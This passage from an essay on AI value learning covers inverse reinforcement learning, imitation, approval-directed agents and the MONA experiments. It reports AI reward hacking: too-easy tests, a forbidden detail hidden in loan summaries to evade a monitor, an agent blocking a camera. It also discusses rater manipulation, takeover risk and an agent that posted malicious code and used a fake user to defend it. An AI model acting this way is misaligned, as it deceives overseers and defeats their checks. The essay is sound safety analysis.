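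A weaker assumption is that each person falls short of optimal by no more than some limit. If designers know that a driver never wastes more than ten minutes, they can rule out every goal under which her route would have wasted more. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, proved that combining such limits across several imperfect people can recover the right set of goals, even if none of those people is close to optimal. They also constructed cases in which standard noisy-choice and ranking methods stay wrong by a fixed amount while their own method gets arbitrarily close. But someone still has to know the limits, and a limit that is too strict could exclude the true goal.

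No realistic model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how much inaccuracy the inference can tolerate. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derived mathematical conditions for this tolerance under the standard models. In the worst case, it is very low. Schwarzer and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the behaviour model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate also mention experiments in which the inferred reward improved as the behaviour model did, so better psychological models should help in at least some practical cases.

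People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer watching such a person, for example a film-goer trying different genres. If the observer assumes only that the film-goer's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which option is best for her but not how much she values the others. In the simplest setting, it can identify the best option by assuming that she wants whatever she chose last, which is close to imitation. The observer can learn much more if it assumes that her choices are somewhat random but based on estimates that gradually become correct.

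Watching someone's choices may not even reveal whether they are biased. Suppose a diner chooses between two restaurants that serve good meals 80% and 40% of the time, but she notices only half of the good meals. Her choices will follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased diner whose restaurants serve good meals 40% and 20% of the time. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved this equivalence. In its simulations, even the best possible classifier, given up to 800 choices, did no better than guessing.

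They had more success with confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. An observer can test for it by making a favoured option fail repeatedly and seeing whether the person abandons it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to distinguish biased from unbiased users fairly reliably. Biechy and colleagues consider this far too disruptive for real users and would prohibit fabricated outcomes. Christiano's complete table would already show how the person responds to such tests. A real system has no such table, so it faces this difficulty in addition to the one he isolated.

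### Will the AI want to be corrected?

Asking the person is a gentler way to get information, but an AI won't necessarily have an incentive to ask. On Arbital, Christiano describes a delivery robot that is 60% confident its user wants the parcel at home and 40% confident she wants it at the office. If the robot always maximized its current best guess, it would give up as much as 0.4 of its score to avoid her.

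Suppose the robot instead treats the right address as a fact it doesn't yet know. It then expects a score of 0.6 if it avoids her and 1 if it meets her, so it would give up as much as 0.4 points to meet her. Both robots have the same beliefs about the parcel, but the first scores its future by its current guess, while the second scores it by whichever address turns out to be right.

The second robot uses one of Christiano's two fixes, an indirect definition of the goal that doesn't change. The other fix, which approval-directed agents and imitators use, is to teach the robot her preferences about how it acts, including that she wouldn't want it to dodge her.

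The indirect definition still needs an error model, because the robot has to know how far to trust what the user says. Suppose it believes that she names the right address with probability q, whichever address is right. Its expected score is then q if it follows her instructions and 0.6 if it ignores her. At q = 0.8, it would give up at most 0.2 in expected score to meet her. If q is between 0.4 and 0.6, it has no reason to meet her, even if she is in fact perfectly reliable.

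Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, raised a related worry about manipulation. In the comments on his post, he imagined a robot that uses more energy if it goes to the office, and a designer who has defined "she wants it at home" as "she says home if asked". The robot would then make her say "home" if it could. Christiano replied that this happens only if the robot's actions can change what counts as her preference. He considered it more natural to model her preference as fixed beforehand and her words as evidence of it. Armstrong answered that he hadn't seen a decent proposal for such a model, and Christiano agreed that specifying how observations relate to preferences is "very difficult".

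Having two reasonable fixes for the robot's avoidance made Christiano more optimistic, but neither tells the designer which error model to use.

### Narrower goals

The difficulty depends largely on how much the AI has to infer. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano describes an ambitious learner that could keep pursuing a person's goals after her death, or rebuild the kind of civilization people would want if humanity disappeared. It would have to answer questions on which people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's and which creatures to care about. He doubted that a single notion of "what I want" exists in many of these cases.

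A narrow learner only has to work out, for example, that the user wants an appointment on Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anyone. If her preferences are inconsistent, it only has to do at least as well as a person would and make changes that people would reliably recognize as improvements. A very capable machine could make far better long-term plans than people can, but a narrow learner might never use that ability. Christiano gave three reasons why narrow learning may be less limited than it looks.

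Some of the goals people pursue now are very general, such as staying in control of their AI systems, acquiring resources and understanding the world better. A narrow learner could use all its ingenuity to pursue these goals while people kept control of whatever it gained. It would need a robust concept of control, but it wouldn't have to resolve questions in population ethics.

An AI may also be able to learn how people want to think a question through, even when it can't infer the answer. It could then help remove mistakes that interfere with what they are trying to do at that moment, such as overlooking an argument they meant to consider. With this help, more time and good advisers, people could work out their distant goals for themselves. The AI would still need an error model, but only for mistakes that people can recognize when someone points them out.

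Christiano's third reason is bootstrapping. If AI assistants help people with their short-term goals, people may be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans, so the assistants never need to learn people's long-term goals.

Wei Dai, who also took part in the discussion of Armstrong's post, doubted that AI would help equally with every kind of thinking. He expected areas that people understand mathematically to benefit first and most, and moral philosophy to be among the last to benefit. People could then become very powerful while still confused or wrong about their values. Christiano accepted that AI might speed up technology more than philosophy, but he thought Dai overestimated the difference, and he tentatively expected philosophical mistakes to do modest harm over the next century or so. He preferred to treat philosophical progress and control of AI as separate problems.

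Shah uses "narrow" differently from Christiano. He defines narrow value learning as any method that produces the behaviour people want in a limited domain but isn't expected to work in unfamiliar circumstances. Imitation is the simplest example, and most IRL research also fits his definition. Christiano's term refers to which goals the AI infers, so a system that imitates someone's emails without representing her goals would be a narrow value learner by Shah's definition but not by Christiano's.

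### What goal inference has in its favour

These objections are strongest when an AI is supposed to outperform the people it learns from. Skalse and Abate point out that when an engineer uses IRL to imitate someone, the inferred goal doesn't need to be that person's real one, as long as it helps the imitation. Shah later became more favourable to the noisy-choice model. In his interview with Filan, he mostly agreed that a useful model mainly needs to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, though he still expected systematic mistakes to mislead it.

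Christiano called goal inference "a particularly promising angle on the AI safety problem". Researchers could start building systems that watch users, infer what they want and help them get it, and people already had uses for such systems. The work would also show fairly clearly whether the ability to control AI was falling behind the ability to build it. He hoped that goal inference could solve difficulties as they arose in each new domain, and he left open the possibility of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in simple domains becoming a building block for a complete solution. He advised researchers working on it to pay particular attention to how they model mistakes, and to the problem of finding a better policy than the one they are learning from.

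## What goes wrong when an AI copies people or seeks their approval

An AI that only copies a person doesn't need an error model, because it doesn't try to do better than she does. Christiano wrote in *Against mimicry*, another post on his blog, that the main advantage of such an AI is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't scheme to take over the world unless the person would do so in its place. But he thought the approach had a serious flaw, because machines and people are good at different things.

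### A robot that is too slow to copy

Christiano gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. She succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and her pile collapses the other 5% of the time. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also fail in a way that looks almost exactly like her failures.

One way to measure how closely a robot copies a person is the probability that both do the same thing on a given try. This probability is 0.05 if the robot always fails. It is 0 if the robot always stacks slowly, because the person never does that. By this measure, the best copy is a robot that fails every time.

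The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, gives the same answer. To calculate the divergence from robot to person, we divide the robot's probability of each thing it might do by the person's probability, take the natural logarithm, and average the results, weighted by the robot's probabilities. A perfect copy scores zero, and a robot that always fails scores ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0. Any slow stacking, however rare, makes the divergence infinite, because the person never stacks slowly.

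Measuring the divergence from person to robot doesn't help. It is infinite whatever this robot does, because the robot can never stack in 3 seconds. Even if the robot could manage a fast stack once in a thousand tries, the best copy by this measure would fail the other 999 times.

The person wants the robot to stack slowly and successfully, but she never demonstrates this. A rater who scored the robot's actions would prefer that behaviour immediately. Christiano therefore thought it sensible to fall back on maximizing a score, either for outcomes, as in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), or for how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour.

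Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, was less worried when he discussed these posts online. He argued that a learner that approximates ideal prediction will learn whatever human behavior it can, but that it might fail like the block-stacker if it had too few examples or approximated badly. More examples would help a robot that hasn't yet learned to stack quickly, but not one whose arm is too slow. Christiano later explained that he had mainly been thinking about bootstrapping, where the AI has to copy a person who already has AI assistants. Such a person may be even harder to match.

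In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggested that the person could adapt to the machine. Hugh (the overseer) and Arthur (the AI) both attempt the task, and a second AI called Eva guesses who produced which result. Each tries to pass for the other, but Hugh must always complete the task. With the blocks, Hugh could slow down to 10 seconds, which would give Arthur a success to copy.

Christiano thought a carefully engineered catastrophe was much less likely in this game because nobody in it optimizes for results in the outside world. But Arthur can learn only what he and Hugh can both do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur doesn't learn to move at all. Cohen thought this sounded more like the worst of both worlds.

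### Actions that mislead the rater

Rating actions solves the robot's problem but creates another. Designers use approval as a stand-in for good consequences, and it is especially likely to be misleading for the very highest-rated actions. In *In defense of maximization*, Christiano gives the example of an overseer who misunderstands an action and believes that its consequences would be impossibly good. An argument might also persuade her by exploiting her weaknesses. In an extreme case, just looking at a proposed action might compromise her computer and give the AI control of the ratings.

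An agent that seeks the highest rating will search for actions like these. Unlike the agent with the apathetic overseer, it gains by misleading the person who rates it.

Christiano responded that because the overseer rates actions rather than consequences, designers only have to worry about deliberate misunderstandings and attacks on the overseer. He considered these much easier to address than every future that might look good but be bad. He also argued that the overseer can get help from AI systems about as capable as the agent, for example by moderating an argument between two of them with rival proposals. Before systems reach that level, slightly weaker ones can help her look for flaws in the rating process, especially flaws that would do irreversible damage the first time an agent exploited them.

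Christiano's last response was to use approval inside the agent as well. The overseer would rate steps in the agent's reasoning and try not to approve of any search for ways to fool her. At some point the agent has to rely on routines that nobody supervises in this way, but these could be weaker than the overseer.

Two of these responses depend on trustworthy assistants, so they are only as good as the bootstrapping that produces those assistants. Christiano knew of no credible scenario in which maximizing approval seemed especially dangerous, and he thought the safeguards might well be enough. Still, he would have been more comfortable with systems that didn't use their ingenuity to exploit their users. His biggest question was whether approval could govern an AI's internal reasoning.

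On Arbital, Ryan Carey objected to Christiano's picture of a large crater of good-enough behaviour. Carey accepted that actions close to what people normally do might be good, but argued that an optimizer doesn't pick among them at random. Suppose an assistant can choose from a million emails that a person might write, and the only harmful one would get the highest rating. An assistant that chooses at random sends it one time in a million, while one that maximizes the rating sends it every time. A compromise called quantilization is to choose at random from, say, the top-rated 1%. That leaves 10,000 emails, so the harmful one goes out one time in 10,000.

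Developers of language models use a related compromise. While training a model to earn reward, they penalize it for moving too far from a model that only predicts text, as measured by KL divergence. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025) that this penalty becomes unreliable for advanced agents if the model they must stay close to only predicts what a trusted person would do. A predictor that is unsure what she would do has to give some probability to things she would never do, and the penalty can then allow the agent to do them.

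### Goals hidden in a predictor

Imitators and approval-directed agents both have to predict people. People make plans, so a good predictor may work out what someone wants and then plan towards it. If it gets the goal slightly wrong, it could bring back the danger Christiano hoped to avoid by not giving the AI a goal.

Yudkowsky objected that an act-based agent might conclude that people take and approve of whatever actions maximize some measure of value. If its version of that measure differed from theirs, it could kill its users because its calculations favoured doing so. Christiano was "not impressed". He thought a person would find it comically bad to predict that people would do or approve of this, so the question was how hard it would be for a machine to notice that the prediction was bad, or at least uncertain. He stood by his argument that even a vague understanding of people would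 rule it out.

In a related exchange in 2016, researchers discussed an argument by Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's. Soares held that a system which predicts planners must do some planning itself, so designers probably need to understand planning before they build such a system. Christiano mostly agreed that the system would have to plan. He also accepted that leaving the planning to training might make things worse, because designers wouldn't understand the resulting planner.

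But Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky about what researchers should do. Yudkowsky wanted an agent to start with the right decision theory and beliefs, while Christiano expected an act-based agent to defer to people, who could correct it later. Christiano also thought researchers should first try to make existing techniques safe, rather than concentrate on problems that future techniques might bring.

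Jessica Taylor worried that a system might be very good at planning but mediocre at working out what people are planning for. It could predict them well throughout training and then occasionally produce a plan for the wrong objective. She wrote that a very accurate predictor would be safe, but a somewhat accurate one might not be. She thought simple pattern recognition might be enough to predict a minute of someone's thinking, but not more than an hour of original research. She wasn't completely convinced by the argument.

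One reply was that if a model makes decisions in a flawed way, there is a similar model without the flaw that predicts better. Training will favour the better model once it includes examples that distinguish the two. In Taylor's scenario, though, those examples might not appear until people are already using the system, which is too late if its first mistake is irreversible.

David Krueger applied the worry to imitation in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a short 2019 post. A flexible learner that favours simple explanations and copies human decisions should learn roughly the planning process behind them, but probably not exactly. For example, a person might plan only a limited distance ahead, while the AI learns to plan as she does but without the limit. Krueger was very unsure how much this mattered and noted that such mistakes might be fairly harmless.

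A learner might leave a person's limit out of its description of her because the description is shorter without it. Suppose this saves 10 bits, which favours the shorter description by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Suppose also that each choice her limit affects is four times as likely under the accurate description. Five such choices cancel the advantage, because 4⁵ is also 1,024, and further ones favour the accurate description. But if every training task is too short for her limit to matter, the learner gets no evidence against the shorter description.

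Cohen answered Krueger with similar reasoning. People in the training data don't take over the world, so a good predictor should quickly reject any theory that implies they would. Krueger called this "a very good argument" but wasn't sure it was decisive. He thought a neural network might first discover planning in general and only later learn the limits of human planning, leaving a dangerous period in between.

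Cohen and Hutter (2025) extend the case for imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. An AI that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person. They also answer six arguments for expecting a catastrophe.

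Cohen and Hutter reply to Krueger that a learner has to explain all its data, and that a theory in which people behave like people in most situations but like perfect planners in a few is needlessly complicated. They also consider an older argument of Yudkowsky's about the part of a predictor that decides what to think about. In principle, this part could make better predictions if it first seized control of more resources. But they point out that its choices have only ever affected the computation it belongs to, so the simplest theory of its effects covers only that computation. Under that theory, it has no reason to try to influence the outside world.

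*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves a formal result that gives some support to the general idea. Its imitator sometimes queries the demonstrator about what to do, but less and less often. If an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, the result puts an upper limit on its probability when the imitator acts instead.

In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's argument, one reader objected that people may have failed to take over the world because they couldn't, not because they didn't want to. History therefore doesn't show what a faithful copy of a person would do with far greater powers. The reader still thought imitation was probably safe, because it was unlikely to produce an AI with such powers. This reason would be less reassuring to anyone who hopes to use bootstrapping to get superhuman abilities from imitation.

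Cohen and Hutter's argument is strongest for systems that already imitate people well, whereas Taylor and Krueger were worried about systems that only partly succeed. Cohen and Hutter also don't extend their reassurance to reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider far more dangerous.

### Rewarding steps instead of outcomes

Training a language model on human ratings, with a reward model to predict them, is already much like approval-direction. If each reply counts as an action, the model learns to give replies that people are likely to rate highly, although the ratings come from ordinary judgements rather than long reflection.

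The resemblance weakens when an AI takes many steps and is scored on the outcome. Training then reinforces any step that helped produce a high score, including steps an overseer would have rejected. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that maximize the immediate reward plus the rewards expected later. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the later rewards with an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's results. In a blog post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah credit the idea of approval to Christiano's approval-directed agents.

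They compared the two methods on three tasks. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem, and then for code that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were too easy. It got a high score, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, its score was lower but its programs were better.

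In the second task, the model summarized a loan application and then made a decision from its summary. It was supposed to leave out one personal detail, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The researchers built the data so that this detail predicted the right decision perfectly, while the permitted information predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the detail in the wording of its summaries. It scored almost perfectly and rarely triggered the monitor. The MONA model scored about 70%, and changing the detail didn't affect its decisions. Both models received the same rewards, so the difference came from whether training let the reward for the decision influence how the model wrote the summary.

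The third task was a grid world in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Each box earned 1 point and each step lost 0.01, so an agent could raise its score by taking a few extra steps to block the camera and push in a second box. An agent that optimized over enough steps learned to do this, while the fully short-sighted MONA agent did not.

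The protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used the resulting score as the approval for the first step, and the hidden messages came back. This is a problem for the part of Christiano's proposal that gives his imagined overseer the benefit of hindsight, because an overseer who judges an action by how well things turned out may reward a trick she doesn't understand.

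An agent trained with MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. The researchers give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and preferred better monitoring for those. MONA also doesn't stop an agent from misleading the overseer with a single action. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that just listed the expected answer to each test. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say that an agent with its own goals might also choose one action that commits it to pursuing those goals later, even though training gives it no incentive to do so.

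So MONA offers some protection against plans that no overseer would have approved, but not much against the problem Christiano discussed in his defence of maximization. It also needs a good source of approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined this using the grid world. In the original team's published data for a neural-network agent, ordinary training led to reward hacking 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. MONA with perfect approval led to reward hacking 0% of the time and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

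Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a score from two simple learned models, one that predicted the intended behaviour and one that predicted hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did what it was supposed to only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most set-ups were run only once. An agent that can barely do the task has little chance to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

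### Christiano's warning in 2026

In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him explaining that he meant AI systems would be pursuing goals and running things, and people could no more stop them than an individual could stop the US military.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a report for Forbes Australia, connects the warning to training on human ratings, a technique Christiano helped create. In Field's paraphrase, Christiano and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton consider the technique a temporary fix, because it gives an AI an incentive to get a high score rather than to help people. Christiano's example was a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software project. When the project's maintainer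 got in the way, the agent used a fake user to argue that the change was reasonable. The maintainer wasn't the agent's overseer, but critics feared this kind of deception from an AI that needs someone's approval.

According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published a few days later, Christiano expected that fixing reward hacks and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. But he didn't think any single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hoped AI systems would find a solution themselves.
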